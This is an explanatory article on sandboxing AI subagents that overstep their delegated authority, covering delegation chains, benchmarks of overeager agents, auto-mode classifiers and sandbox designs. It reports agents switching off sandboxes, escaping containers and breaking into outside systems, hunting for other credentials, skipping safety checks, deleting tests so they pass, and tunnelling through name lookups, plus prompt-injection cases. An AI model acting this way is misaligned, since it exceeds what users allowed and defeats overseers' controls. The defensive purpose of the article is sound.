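# Sandboxing subagents that exceed their delegated authority

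## Delegation chains, and what a sandbox does in them

A sandbox is an environment that limits, from outside a program, which files the program can open, which network addresses it can reach, and which other programs it can start or disturb. Software engineers have long used sandboxes to run code they do not trust. They now also use them for AI agents, which run commands on real computers, often for hours and with nobody checking each step. Many of these agents delegate parts of their work to other agents, which sometimes do more than anybody asked or allowed.

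An *agent* here is a language model running in a loop with tools. The model proposes an action, such as a shell command or a request to a web service. A program around the model, often called the harness or framework, carries out the action and returns the result, and the model then proposes the next action. Claude Code (Anthropic), Codex CLI (OpenAI), Gemini CLI (Google) and the open-source OpenHands are programming agents of this kind. An *orchestrator* is the agent that receives the user's task and delegates parts of it to other agents. A *subagent* carries out a part delegated by another agent, and may delegate pieces of that part in turn. The *delegation chain* runs from the user through the orchestrator to the last subagent.

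### How a task and its authority travel

The orchestrator reads the user's request, divides the work and writes a text instruction for each subagent, which typically works from that instruction rather than the user's own words.

*Delegated authority* is what a subagent has permission to do for its task, and in most proposed designs it narrows as it passes down the chain. *Bounded Agents* (2026) expresses this as a formula, S(pᵢ) = S(pᵢ₋₁) ⊓ S_role(pᵢ). The scope S of the agent at position i is whatever the previous agent's scope and its own role's scope both allow. If the orchestrator may change only billing code, and the role of "test repairer" covers code in any repository, then the test repairer may change only billing code. In this design the infrastructure computes the overlap, so a subagent cannot set its own limits.

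Real delegation chains can lose information about who the user is and what they wanted. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a chain in which the orchestrator summarises the task and gives the subagent a partial description, and the subagent then calls a tool with a credential that identifies the running software but not the user. A *credential* is a key, token or password that a service accepts as proof of the right to act. The service receives a valid credential with no indication of what the user wanted.

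Often the subagent does not even have to choose a credential, because it has *ambient authority*, which a program has because of where it runs or which user it runs as, without naming that authority for each action. A developer who has logged in to a code-hosting service on a laptop can push to every repository the account covers, and so can any program started from that developer's shell, including a subagent, whatever its instructions. The term comes from the theory of capability systems, in which a program acts on something through a handle that both identifies it and carries permission to use it. The Docs.rs documentation for *ambient-authority 0.0.2*, a small programming library, defines ambient authority as whatever a program can do to the outside world that no handle represents. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) disputes the common belief that capability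 systems are formally equivalent to access control lists, which record who may use what.

### Permitted, able, done

Suppose an orchestrator asks a subagent to repair a failing billing test and push the fix to one repository, which means uploading it to the shared copy of a project's code. The subagent has credentials that can push to 12 repositories and delete 3 databases. (These numbers are invented, here and wherever the example reappears.) Counting one change per target, the subagent can make 15 remote changes, but the orchestrator delegated only 1.

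The subagent was permitted to make only that single push, but it is able to make all 15 changes. Neither number is enough to predict what it actually does. An *excess of authority* is any action outside the delegated authority, whatever its cause and whether or not the subagent crossed a technical barrier. Fourteen of the 15 changes would be an excess, and the remaining one could be too. If the subagent makes the billing test pass by deleting the test, it has done something nobody asked for, but counting targets would miss this because the push went to the right repository.

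A sandbox limits what an agent can do, which Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* contrasts with supervising what the agent does. Anthropic's sandbox for Claude Code lets the agent read files and write inside the project folder, and denies all network access by default. It matters that the operating system enforces these rules and not the agent. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, cites a test in which Claude Code ran into a sandbox restriction and switched the sandbox off so that it could continue (CoSAI, 2026).

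Because a sandbox limits only what a subagent is able to do, the subagent can exceed its authority while staying within the sandbox. CoSAI describes a consumer agent that was booking a gym class in August 2026. The gym's booking interface did not check whose reservation a caller was cancelling, and the agent cancelled a stranger's. Isolation would not have helped, because the agent had legitimate access to the interface but was not entitled to use it to cancel someone else's reservation.

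An agent doing a proper task can also commit a *sandbox escape*, which means reaching something that the sandbox's builders meant to put out of reach. Anthropic's engineers report that Claude models have "helpfully" escaped a sandbox to complete a task. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed a more serious case, which CoSAI summarises. During an internal test of hacking skills, OpenAI's models chained previously unknown software flaws to leave a sealed environment. Without being told to attack a real company, they then broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

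Models can sometimes get out of a sandbox because the people who set it up left a way open. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* calls these cases misconfigurations and distinguishes them from escapes, in which a model exploits a weakness in the sandbox. A review of evaluations that Anthropic had run inside its own sandbox tooling found no escapes to external resources, but it did find various misconfigurations that models had used. None of these led to a compromise of outside systems. An earlier review of evaluations involving third-party environments had a worse result. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Claude models reaching the internet and gaining unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations.

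An escape can even be authorised. A simulated user asked Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, to break out of its container and send a message, and it did so. CoSAI adds that the model then posted details of its exploit on several public websites, which nobody had requested. The escape was within its authority and the posting was not. Applied to the billing test, the possibilities look like this:

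| What the subagent does | Exceeds its authority? | Escapes the sandbox? |
|---|---|---|
| Pushes the fix to the billing repository | No | No |
| Uses the same key to push a "matching" change to a second repository | Yes | No |
| Exploits a sandbox flaw to download a package that the test needs | Yes: the task had permission, the route did not | Yes |
| Exploits the flaw in a security drill, because the user asked it to try | No | Yes |

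### Why subagents exceed their authority

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* draws on a company log of incidents and gives four reasons why an agent may take a dangerous action. One is *prompt injection*, in which somebody plants instructions in a file, a web page or a tool's output, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. For example, the billing subagent might open an error report containing an instruction to upload the configuration folder.

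An agent can exceed its authority by mistake, without an attacker involved. It may take a shared resource for a test copy, or misjudge what the user meant. In one logged case, a user asked an agent to cancel "my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which might have belonged to someone else.

Overeager behaviour is harder to spot because the agent understands the goal and is working towards it. One agent hit an authentication error and began searching environment variables and configuration files for other access tokens. After a deployment failed a safety check, another agent retried it with a flag that skips the check. Either action could look like competent troubleshooting. The remaining reason on Anthropic's list is a model pursuing its own goal, which the company said it was not seeing in practice at the time of writing.

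In a delegation chain, an agent may also exceed its authority because the orchestrator passes on too much. The orchestrator may grant broader access than the job needs, or restate the goal and leave out the limits. *MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a July 2026 incident in which a user asked a Codex agent to clean up one project directory, and a subagent issued a command that deleted most of the user's home directory. OpenAI traced the loss to an agent running with full access to the file system, which the user's request had not authorised. A subagent would struggle to notice such an error. Anthropic points out that the orchestrator's instruction takes the place of the user's message inside the subagent, so whatever it requests looks fully authorised.

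### How often it happens

Several research groups have measured this in 2026, and their figures need some care, because they count different things.

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces OverEager-Gen, a benchmark of ordinary requests with no attacker involved. It counts an action as overeager if the prompt did not authorise it, explicitly or implicitly, and the action either changes something or reads a location listed as sensitive. In one scenario, the task is to tidy a directory of five files. Two are rubbish, and another holds the only copy of the production credentials. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, deleted all five, which would have earned full marks on a test that checked only whether the agent had finished the job.

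The researchers kept only scenarios that an agent could complete without overstepping and that separated a scripted cautious agent from a scripted reckless one, which left 500. They ran these on 15 pairings of four agent products with six models, about 7,500 runs in all, and recorded shell commands, internal tool calls and the state of the files before and after. Fixed rules flagged an average of 10.8% of runs as overeager. A human check of 50 runs suggests that this figure is somewhat high, because although the rules caught every real violation, about a quarter of the runs they flagged were false alarms, all in one type of scenario.

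A smaller experiment used 76 scenarios, each in two versions that differed only in whether the prompt stated what the user consents to. Claude Code running the model GLM-4.6 overstepped in 0.0% of runs with that statement and 17.1% without it. For Sonnet 4.6, the rates were 3.9% and 15.8%. Qu and colleagues treat this mainly as a warning to benchmark designers, since a prompt that spells out the scope no longer tests whether an agent can infer it. The result is also a reason to state the scope in all of an orchestrator's handoff instructions, though the benefit may be modest. When the researchers also varied four other features of the scenarios, the difference for GLM-4.6 shrank to 2.6 percentage points.

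*SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping team, tested four agent products with five models each, at 500 runs per pairing, and found overeager behaviour in 19.51% of the 10,000 runs. Rates for individual pairings ranged from 4.8% to 57.2%. The tasks were all benign, but the researchers tried harder than in the earlier study to elicit the behaviour. They added small nudges to the prompts or files, and their software gave extra runs to the kinds of scenario that had already produced violations most often. They therefore call the result an elicitation rate, which is higher than ordinary work would produce. They also counted any net addition or removal of files in the workspace as overeager, including changes that a user would have welcomed.

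The results for OpenHands show how much such choices matter. It had the lowest rates of the four products in OverEager-Gen and by far the highest in SNARE. With Sonnet 4.6, its rate was 1.1% in the first and 42.8% in the second. Both studies conclude that the framework around a model matters more than the model. That may well be right, but neither ranking is a good basis for choosing a framework until you know what it counts.

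AuthorizationBench, from October 2026, goes beyond programming. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built 286 tasks from 44 documented cases of agents overstepping their authority. The tasks cover ten fields, including travel, finance and healthcare. Each task specifies the user's instruction, what would count as finishing it, and which actions would fall outside it. The test environment deliberately left those actions possible, on the principle that being able to delete a file is not permission to delete it. Four models, each tested at two levels of reasoning effort and in three harnesses, produced 6,864 runs, of which 19.2% went outside the authorisation. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across configurations. The average is very close to SNARE's, but this looks like coincidence, since Zhang and colleagues counted only the actions on their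 list and may have missed others.

They also sorted the pressures that lead an agent to exceed its authority into 14 types. Five come from the user's instructions or settings, such as a vague scope or an old instruction that no longer applies, and nine come from the agent's environment, such as a permitted route that takes more steps than a forbidden shortcut. Only two involve malice. On 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped more under ordinary pressure (23.5%) than under planted instructions (17.6%), so a defence aimed only at attackers would miss much of the problem. More reasoning made almost no difference, with rates of 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped less (14.0% against 21.6%), but this is a correlation and the "user" was another language model.

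Unlike these three benchmarks, MasDrift varies the length of the delegation chain. Xu and colleagues wrote 600 office tasks in which the user reserves certain steps for later approval, such as asking for a batch of payments to be prepared but not issued. A single agent carried out a reserved action in at most 1% of tasks. The rate was 2.7% with one level of supervising agents above the workers and 19.8% with three levels. Without any attacker or trick, agents kept the goal each time they restated the task but weakened or dropped the reservation. The deeper hierarchies also had more agents and more handoffs, so depth may not be the only cause. Networks of agents working as equals stayed below 1%, though they finished fewer tasks. Still, this is the most direct evidence that delegation itself leads agents to exceed their authority.

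Teams can also fail in nearly the opposite way. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found that teams of Claude agents mostly did worse on safety goals than a single agent, partly because members kept to their own subtasks and left problems with the overall task to others.

### Lowering a probability and limiting damage

Anthropic splits the risk of running an agent into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Developers reduce the likelihood by training models to respect limits and by using classifiers to check their actions before they run. In Claude Code's automatic approval mode, "auto mode", the classifier is a language model that reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, and blocks any actions that look dangerous and unauthorised.

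Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 overeager actions from real sessions, and it let through about 17%, or roughly nine. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorised by the user. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), the classifier took this to cover a force push, which overwrites the shared history. In a delegation chain, the orchestrator's instructions can be mistaken for the user's consent, so Anthropic also runs the classifier when the orchestrator delegates a task.

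Auto mode does much better than people who click through approval requests all day. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a later trial in which 1,053 paid testers each met one clearly dangerous command in the middle of a coding session. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, and auto mode stopped 89%. Ambiguous requests are harder to judge. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an outside stress test on deliberately ambiguous requests, in which 81% of the unauthorised actions got past auto mode. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems, and writes that auto mode does not eliminate risk.

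Missed attempts to overstep add up, even with a good classifier. If 19.2% of tasks include such an attempt and the classifier misses 17% of them, then 0.192 × 0.17, or about 3.3% of tasks, end with an unauthorised action carried out. The two figures come from different agents and different tasks, so this is only an illustration. Over 100 independent tasks, the chance of at least one unauthorised action is 1 − 0.967¹⁰⁰, or about 96%. Better training and better classifiers are worth having because they would lower that chance, but the calculation puts no limit on the effect of an action that gets through, which could be anything from a stray file to a deleted database.

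A subagent's *blast radius* is everything it could damage if it did the worst that its environment and credentials allow. In the billing example, this covers 12 repositories and 3 databases, whether the classifier misses 17% of bad actions or 1%. A sandbox that blocks the databases' network addresses removes them from the blast radius, whatever led the subagent to try to delete them. Sandboxes can have flaws or be misconfigured, but this protection does not depend on the subagent's judgement or on a classifier's interpretation of what the user meant. If all 12 repositories are on one host, blocking network addresses cannot protect the 11 that the subagent has no need to change, because it must reach that host to push its fix to the billing repository. Protecting them requires a credential that the host accepts only for the billing repository.

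## Turning a delegated task into limits on files, network and processes

An operating system can enforce limits on files, network and processes, but not an instruction like "repair the billing test", so somebody has to translate the task into such limits before the subagent starts. The usual procedure is to list what the task needs, deny everything else, and then set the exact limits.

The billing subagent needs to read the repository, edit the code, run the tests, install the packages the tests import, and push one change. It does not need access to the developer's home folder, the 3 databases or the other 11 repositories.

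The first version of such a list is often incomplete because an agent decides what to run as it works. In 30.8% of the agent sessions that *Readie* (2026) examines, the agent imported new packages after its first turn. Anthropic recommends starting with a restrictive policy, reviewing what the sandbox blocks, and widening the policy where the work requires it. Whoever operates the delegation chain should make those changes, because limits don't constrain a subagent that can widen them itself.

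*Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation* (2026) expresses a deny-by-default policy as four conditions. In a slightly simplified notation, P is the program together with everything it starts, W is a writable folder, R is a set of read-only paths, and T is a time limit:

- writes(P) ⊆ W
- reads(P) ⊆ W ∪ R
- network(P) = ∅
- time(P) ≤ T

The program can write only inside W, read only inside W and R, make no network connections, and run no longer than T. Blocking every folder outside W and R is safer than listing forbidden folders, because such a list leaves open any dangerous folder its author forgot.

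### Files

A sandbox often gets its files through *mounts*, which make a chosen folder on the host (the machine outside the sandbox) available inside the sandbox. Claude Cowork, an agent for general office work, has three mount modes: read-only, read-write, and read-write without deletion. The no-deletion mode would have prevented the loss of the only copy of the production credentials in the directory-tidying test described earlier, but it still lets an agent overwrite a file's contents.

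An *overlay* can collect changes in a separate layer and leave the original files untouched, so that someone can check the changes before they take effect. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) describes an open-source sandbox that works this way. Each job gets a copy of the repository without its version history or recognised credential files. The job returns its changes as a patch, and the host checks every file in the patch before applying any of them.

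Read access deserves as much care as write access. By default, Claude Code's sandbox lets shell commands read almost the whole computer, so an operator has to explicitly block access to the home folder. In an internal security exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher sent an employee a ready-made prompt that looked like routine setup work but also told Claude Code to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instruction came from the user, the model's defences had nothing unusual to detect. A sandbox that hid the credentials folder or blocked the outside address would have stopped the theft.

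File limits and network limits depend on each other. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* points out that an agent without network limits can send away any file it can read, while an agent without file limits can escape the sandbox and regain network access.

### Network

The strictest practical arrangement gives the sandbox no network connection of its own, only a local channel to a *proxy*, a program outside the sandbox that forwards requests to permitted hosts and refuses the rest. A program in the sandbox that doesn't use the proxy then gets no connection, rather than an unfiltered one. The proxy can also add credentials to requests, so that the keys stay outside the sandbox.

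The host should also translate domain names into network addresses for the sandbox. According to Ghosh, OpenAI reported in September 2026 that a research agent in a training sandbox had reached an outside chatbot by tunnelling through name lookups, which the network filter did not cover. Ghosh's sandbox cannot make these lookups, so the host makes them. It refuses private addresses and addresses where programs on a cloud machine can get its credentials, then connects to the exact address it checked.

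### Processes

One shell command can start a test runner, which may start dozens of other programs, so every child process has to inherit the limits. The operating system enforces this in Claude Code's sandbox. A policy should also cap the number of processes, memory use and running time, and stop every process at the deadline so that no background job keeps running after the task ends.

*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a lightweight Linux sandbox that caps resource use by intercepting programs' requests to the operating system. Wang and Zheng consider this adequate for accidental overuse, but recommend *cgroups*, the resource limits built into Linux, against a program trying to exhaust the machine's resources. A sandbox should also hide control channels to powerful programs on the host. For example, access to Docker's control socket amounts to access to the whole host.

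### The policy for the billing test

Put together, the policy might look like this (the caps are invented):

| Resource | Limit |
|---|---|
| Billing source code | Read and write |
| Billing tests | Read and write, no deletion |
| Build configuration, language tools, system libraries | Read only |
| Temporary folder | Read and write, erased at the end |
| Home folder, other projects, control sockets | Not visible |
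| Network | Only through the proxy, to the code host and the package registry |
| Processes | At most 64, with 4 GB of memory and 20 minutes between them |

In the project settings of Claude Code, most of the file and network rules become:

```json
{
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "failIfUnavailable": true,
    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false,
    "filesystem": {
      "denyRead": ["~/"],
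      "allowRead": ["."],
      "denyWrite": ["./.claude", "./build-config"]
    },
    "network": {
      "allowedDomains": ["code.internal", "packages.internal"]
    }
  }
}
```

The dot stands for the project folder, which sandboxed commands can write to by default. Denying writes to the `.claude` folder keeps those commands from editing this policy. An outer layer has to enforce the no-deletion rule and the process caps.

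Two of these settings close gaps in Anthropic's documented defaults. If the sandbox cannot start, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands without it by default. Enabling `failIfUnavailable` makes this an error instead. Claude may also retry a failed command outside the sandbox if the user approves, unless `allowUnsandboxedCommands` is set to false.

An operator can tighten the policy further by splitting the task into stages, each with its own limits. Wang and Zheng observe that installing packages requires the network but running the tests afterwards should not.

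### What the sandbox shares with the host

Sandboxing technologies of very different strength can enforce the same policy. They differ mainly in how they treat the *kernel*, the core of the operating system. The kernel carries out the file, network and process operations that programs request through *system calls*. If the sandbox and the host share a kernel, a flaw in that kernel may let a program escape the sandbox.

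*Operating-system sandboxes* use the host's kernel to restrict a process. On Linux, Bubblewrap starts a program with a reduced view of the files, processes and network. Seatbelt, part of macOS, checks a program's operations against a profile. Neither needs a separate system image or a virtual machine.

*Containers*, such as Docker's, package a program with the files and libraries it needs. Each container has its own file system, process list and network, but sends its system calls directly to the host's kernel.

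*gVisor* adds a layer between the container and that kernel. It intercepts system calls and handles most of them in an ordinary program, so hostile code has to break gVisor first, and even then it has only limited access to the real kernel.

A *microVM* is a small virtual machine with its own kernel and very few virtual devices. Firecracker, which Amazon uses for some of its cloud services, runs microVMs. To escape, code that takes over the kernel inside a microVM still has to break the host program that runs it.

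*AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) compared five products built on containers, gVisor and microVMs, all on one server with default settings. Under a light workload, the Firecracker microVM product made 13 different system calls to the host, gVisor 33 and the container product 57. The paper also checked for 28 possible leaks of host details, such as the processor model or disk serial numbers. Firecracker leaked none, gVisor 2 and the container product 10.

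A product's category is still an imperfect guide to its strength. Andronchik and Lokhmakov tested whether sandboxed code could reach 14 system features that past exploits have used. gVisor left 5 accessible and the Firecracker product left 7, but two other microVM products left 11 and 12, about as many as the container product (11). One of those two microVM products exposed an interface for creating more virtual machines. The container product ran in Docker's privileged mode, which disables several standard protections. An accessible feature is not necessarily exploitable, but these results are a good reason to check a product's defaults before relying on its category.

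### Start-up time and memory

Published start-up times vary widely, partly because researchers measure up to different points. Wang and Zheng give approximate figures for starting a sandbox. *Nanvix* (2026) measures the time until a small web server inside the sandbox sends its first reply, and *Goldilocks Isolation* (2025) measures the time until a complete container is running.

| Technology | Wang and Zheng | *Nanvix* | *Goldilocks Isolation* |
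|---|---|---|---|
| Plain process, no sandbox | – | 3 ms | – |
| Bubblewrap | 30 ms | – | – |
| Docker | 300 ms | – | 572 ms |
| gVisor | 200 ms | 161 ms | 684 ms |
| Firecracker | 100 ms | 1,055 ms | 2,422 ms |

Anthropic cites a boot time of under 125 ms for Firecracker, counting only the virtual machine. The longer times also include work such as setting up the network or starting a container inside the machine. Starting from a *snapshot*, a saved copy of a machine that has already booted, cut the *Nanvix* figure from 1,055 to 69 ms.

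A two-second sandbox startup hardly matters for a subagent that works for 20 minutes, but it would if the harness started a new sandbox for every shell command, since an agent can run dozens of commands a minute.

Firecracker itself adds less than 5 MiB of memory, but the operating system inside the virtual machine needs memory too. *Quark* (2023) measured an overhead of 184 MB for Kata Containers, which runs containers inside lightweight virtual machines, compared with none for an ordinary container. A sandbox also usually keeps its memory while the agent waits for the model's next reply. *TideSand* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that processors and memory made up between 16% and 74% of the total cost of running an agent, depending on which of three OpenAI models the agent used. That share will tend to rise as models get cheaper.

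An operating-system sandbox suits short commands on a developer's own machine. Containers suit teams that already build and run them. gVisor gives better protection on shared servers and doesn't need hardware virtualisation, but it can slow down programs that make many system calls. In a web-server test in *Goldilocks Isolation*, which presents a competing product, gVisor took 220 ms and Docker took 15 ms. For hostile code on shared machines, Wang and Zheng recommend a microVM over their own tool. A microVM also makes sense for an unattended subagent that handles untrusted material.

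Convenience also matters, because a sandbox doesn't protect people who find it too awkward to use. In an informal survey reported in *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026), fewer than 40% of 68 coding-agent users ran their agents in a sandbox. The respondents came largely from the author's professional and university circles, so the true rate could be quite different.

### Three designs from Anthropic

Anthropic isolates its three agent products in different ways, depending partly on how well the user can supervise the agent. The chat service claude.ai runs code on Anthropic's servers in a gVisor container whose files last for one session. The code never runs on the user's computer, so the main concern is protecting Anthropic's infrastructure and isolating customers from one another. The drawback is that Claude cannot access the user's own files and has no lasting workspace.

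Claude Code works on the developer's machine and needs real files and tools to be useful. At first it asked permission for every write, shell command and network request. Users approved about 93% of these prompts, and Anthropic found that they paid less attention to each one as the number grew. Most of the requests may have been harmless, so the approval rate alone does not prove carelessness, but the later trial with paid testers showed that people do approve dangerous commands.

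Anthropic responded with an operating-system sandbox that lets commands run inside it without asking the user for permission. It uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. Permission prompts fell by 84% in the company's internal use. This figure measures interruptions, not accidents prevented, though fewer prompts may let users give more attention to those that remain.

Cowork's users often cannot judge whether a shell command is safe, so Anthropic did not want their safety to depend on approving one. Cowork runs code in a full virtual machine that can access only two folders on the host, the one the user has selected and Claude's own settings folder. Originally the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, so Cowork was unusable whenever the machine failed to start. Anthropic therefore moved the agent's loop outside and kept code execution inside. The strong isolation also prevents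 companies' security software on employees' computers from monitoring activity inside the virtual machine.

Anthropic concludes that isolation should be stronger when the user is less able to oversee the agent. By that standard, a subagent needs something close to Cowork's design even if the user is an expert, because usually nobody reads its commands as they run.

### What a command sandbox leaves outside

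Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers shell commands and the programs they start. Anthropic warns that other parts of a session still run directly on the host. These include the built-in tools for reading and editing files, *tool servers* (which connect the agent to other programs and services), and *hooks* (commands the harness runs automatically at set points).

Under the billing policy, a shell command trying to read a key in the home folder will fail. The built-in file tool follows Claude Code's permission rules instead, so the operator has to deny the folder in those rules as well. A database tool server would be a larger gap because it runs on the host and could reach the 3 databases even though the proxy's list leaves them out.

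A repository can contain hooks. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of flaws that let a downloaded project run code before the user had agreed to trust its folder. In the most direct case, Claude Code ran a hook from the project's settings on start-up. Anthropic fixed the flaws by making Claude Code wait until the user has agreed before it reads such settings.

The general remedy is to put the whole agent process inside the boundary, including its file tools, tool servers and hooks. A container, a virtual machine or a standalone version of Claude Code's sandbox can do this. The list of permitted hosts then has to include the model provider, because the agent's loop now calls the model from inside the boundary. Anthropic considers the command sandbox insufficient on its own for fully unattended runs.

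A similar weakness exists outside programming. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, examined four general-purpose assistants that users can extend with third-party add-ons. All four enforced their file restrictions at the same privilege level as the code that processes incoming text, so an attacker who takes over that code may be able to disable the restrictions.

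### An experiment with 74 attacks

In an October 2026 experiment, Commey's *Names Are Not Objects* measured how much these gaps matter. The experiment assumes an attacker already controls the agent completely. Commey scripted 74 attacks on a small Python project and checked whether each achieved its goal, for example by looking for a stolen secret or a changed file. With no defence, all 74 succeeded.

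One configuration used an allowlist of tools, commands and hosts, similar to those in existing products. Another added a command sandbox, which let programs read any file but write only to the workspace and a temporary folder, and blocked network access. The sandbox did not confine the agent process itself.

Commey's own design prevents the agent process from opening even its own workspace. The agent must send each request to a checking program outside that process, which works out what the request would affect before deciding whether to allow it. This matters because many known exploits get approval for a harmless-looking name, such as a file path, that actually leads to something protected. Any program the checker starts runs in a sandbox with matching rules. The checker holds some sensitive requests until a person has reviewed them.

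| Kind of attack | Attacks | Succeed against allowlist | Succeed against allowlist and command sandbox | Succeed against Commey's design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching protected files | 15 | 11 | 7 | 0 (5 held) |
| Misusing permitted programs | 21 | 18 | 12 | 0 (2 held) |
| Planting files that outside programs run later | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 (5 held) |
| Misusing the network | 9 | 8 | 8 | 2 (1 held) |
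| Forging or replaying requests | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Misusing approvals | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Acting without going through the checks | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 (1 held) |
| **Total** | **74** | **66** | **56** | **2 (14 held)** |

The allowlist stopped 8 attacks, and the allowlist and command sandbox together stopped 18. Commey's design blocked 58, held 14 for review and let 2 through, both of which sent a disguised secret to a permitted host. When Commey removed only the confinement around the agent process, successful attacks rose from 2 to 12 because the agent could bypass the checker. This strongly supports putting the whole agent inside the boundary.

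The comparison somewhat exaggerates the weakness of command sandboxes. Eleven of the attacks involve forged requests and approvals, which the simpler configurations do not check. The command sandbox stopped 18 of the other 63. Commey also wrote both the attacks and the defence, and only approximated the sandboxes in existing products. The 14 attacks held for review are stopped only if the reviewer refuses them, and people who approve 93% of prompts might not.

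The design also prevents some ordinary work. It completed 43 of 46 single operations, with 8 requests for approval, but only 4 of 7 longer workflows. The simpler configurations completed all of them. One reason is that the design does not let the programs it runs start other programs, which many build tools and test runners need to do. The delay is small, at about 4 ms for a minimal request.

### What these limits cannot express

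If the billing subagent also has to issue a refund through a payment service, the proxy can permit the service's host. If the proxy decrypts the traffic, it can also restrict the kind of request, as Wang and Zheng's sandbox does. For example, it could let the subagent create a refund but not delete an account. As with the gym reservation, such rules cannot restrict whose record a request changes, because a refund to the right customer and one to a stranger may differ only in a customer number inside the request. Ghosh says his system has the same kind of limit, since it controls whom the agent may contact but not the content of its messages.

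The amount of a refund is also hard to control with these limits. Refunds of $5 and $5,000 can go to the same network address in the same form, and the caps on memory and running time limit only what the subagent uses on its own machine. A payment service could enforce a spending limit and restrict the subagent to one customer if it knows what the user authorised.

The purpose of an action is even harder to check. A subagent might send the same request for a customer's address whether it is correcting an invoice or compiling a marketing list, so even a service that examines every field of the request cannot tell how the subagent will use the address.

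## One sandbox for the whole chain or one for each subagent

An operator can run the orchestrator and all its subagents in one sandbox, or give each subagent its own narrower sandbox. A shared sandbox is simpler and can protect the host just as well. But it cannot restrict a subagent to what its own task requires, because its policy has to permit everything that any agent in the chain needs.

Suppose the orchestrator in the billing example delegates three jobs. A report reader goes through customers' error reports to find the failing test, a record checker looks up one invoice in a database, and a test repairer edits the code and pushes the fix. A shared sandbox gives each subagent access to all the files and network addresses that any of the three needs, while separate sandboxes give each one only what its own job needs. In the shared sandbox, the report reader can reach the code host and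 the database, though its job requires neither. It is also the subagent most exposed to prompt injection, because it reads text written by strangers.

### What a child gets from its parent

*Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) treats a coding agent as a kind of operating system and looks for counterparts in current agents to 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks. It finds none for 65 of them, mostly protections such as separate privilege levels and limits on memory. A sandbox around the whole agent doesn't close these gaps, because they are inside the sandbox.

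Thirteen experiments then tested 25 of the mechanisms on Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. Every run started in a fresh container with no route to the internet, and all three products used the same model, gpt-6.1-sol. In some runs, a script replaced the model and issued the product's own tool calls, which shows whether the harness blocks an action regardless of what a model would do. In the other runs, the model chose the actions. The researchers judged each result from the state of the container because a tool's own output could be wrong. For example, one tool printed "deleted" for a command that the product had refused.

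Li and colleagues tested whether a subagent could write a file outside the workspace, with five runs in each of three permission modes on each product. In all 45 runs the child could write there exactly when its parent could, so starting a subagent neither bypassed the parent's limits nor tightened them. The runs were scripted, so they show what one version of each product enforces by default, but they do not measure how often a model would try to write outside the workspace.

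Another experiment shows that agents sharing a sandbox can be exposed to each other. Under all three products, a process could read the environment variables of another process belonging to the same user, and programs often keep keys there. When the researchers asked the model to read a secret stored this way, it printed the value in 9 of 15 runs. In Gemini CLI, the model masked the secret every time, but the harness did not require it to. A separate sandbox with its own process list would have hidden the other process.

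Other products have different inheritance rules. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven coding harnesses as of July 2026. In Codex CLI, a subagent inherited its parent's sandbox and command rules. In OpenCode, an open-source programming agent with no operating-system sandbox, a subagent inherited only its parent's prohibitions and its rules on folders outside the project. A command that needed the user's approval in the parent might therefore not need it in the subagent.

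OpenCode's newer *Permissions* documentation describes an even looser arrangement, in which a custom subagent uses its own permissions rather than a subset of its parent's. The default policy allows almost everything, including access to files outside the project, so an agent barred from editing could delegate the edit to a subagent whose definition lacks that restriction. Operators can close this gap with a global policy, which blocks an action even if an agent's own rules allow it.

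| Inheritance rule | Example | Can the child do more than its parent? |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the parent's limits | Codex CLI | No, but it can do just as much |
| Copy only the prohibitions | OpenCode in July 2026 | Yes, wherever the parent has no explicit prohibition |
| Use the child's own rules | OpenCode's newer documentation | Yes |
| Keep only what parent and child both have | Tools in Hermes, an open-source agent | No, and it can do less |

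Only the last rule keeps a subagent within its parent's limits and lets an operator narrow them for the task. Hermes also removes six tools from every subagent by default, which prevents it from starting further subagents or writing to memory. LangChain's *permissions* describes a riskier approach, in which a subagent's file rules, if it has its own, replace the parent's.

In Claude Code an operator can give each subagent its own list of tools, but according to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, an entry meant to block only `git push` removes the subagent's whole shell. A rule in the general settings can block just that command, but it applies to the main conversation too. Anthropic also warns that if the parent runs in auto mode, or in a mode that accepts edits or bypasses approval, every subagent inherits that mode and the operator cannot override it for any of them.

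Running a subagent as a separate process does not by itself separate its authority from its parent's. Pi, a minimal coding agent, starts each subagent this way. The subagent gets a fresh conversation, but its process still has all the permissions of the user who started it.

### Conditions on resources, memory and termination

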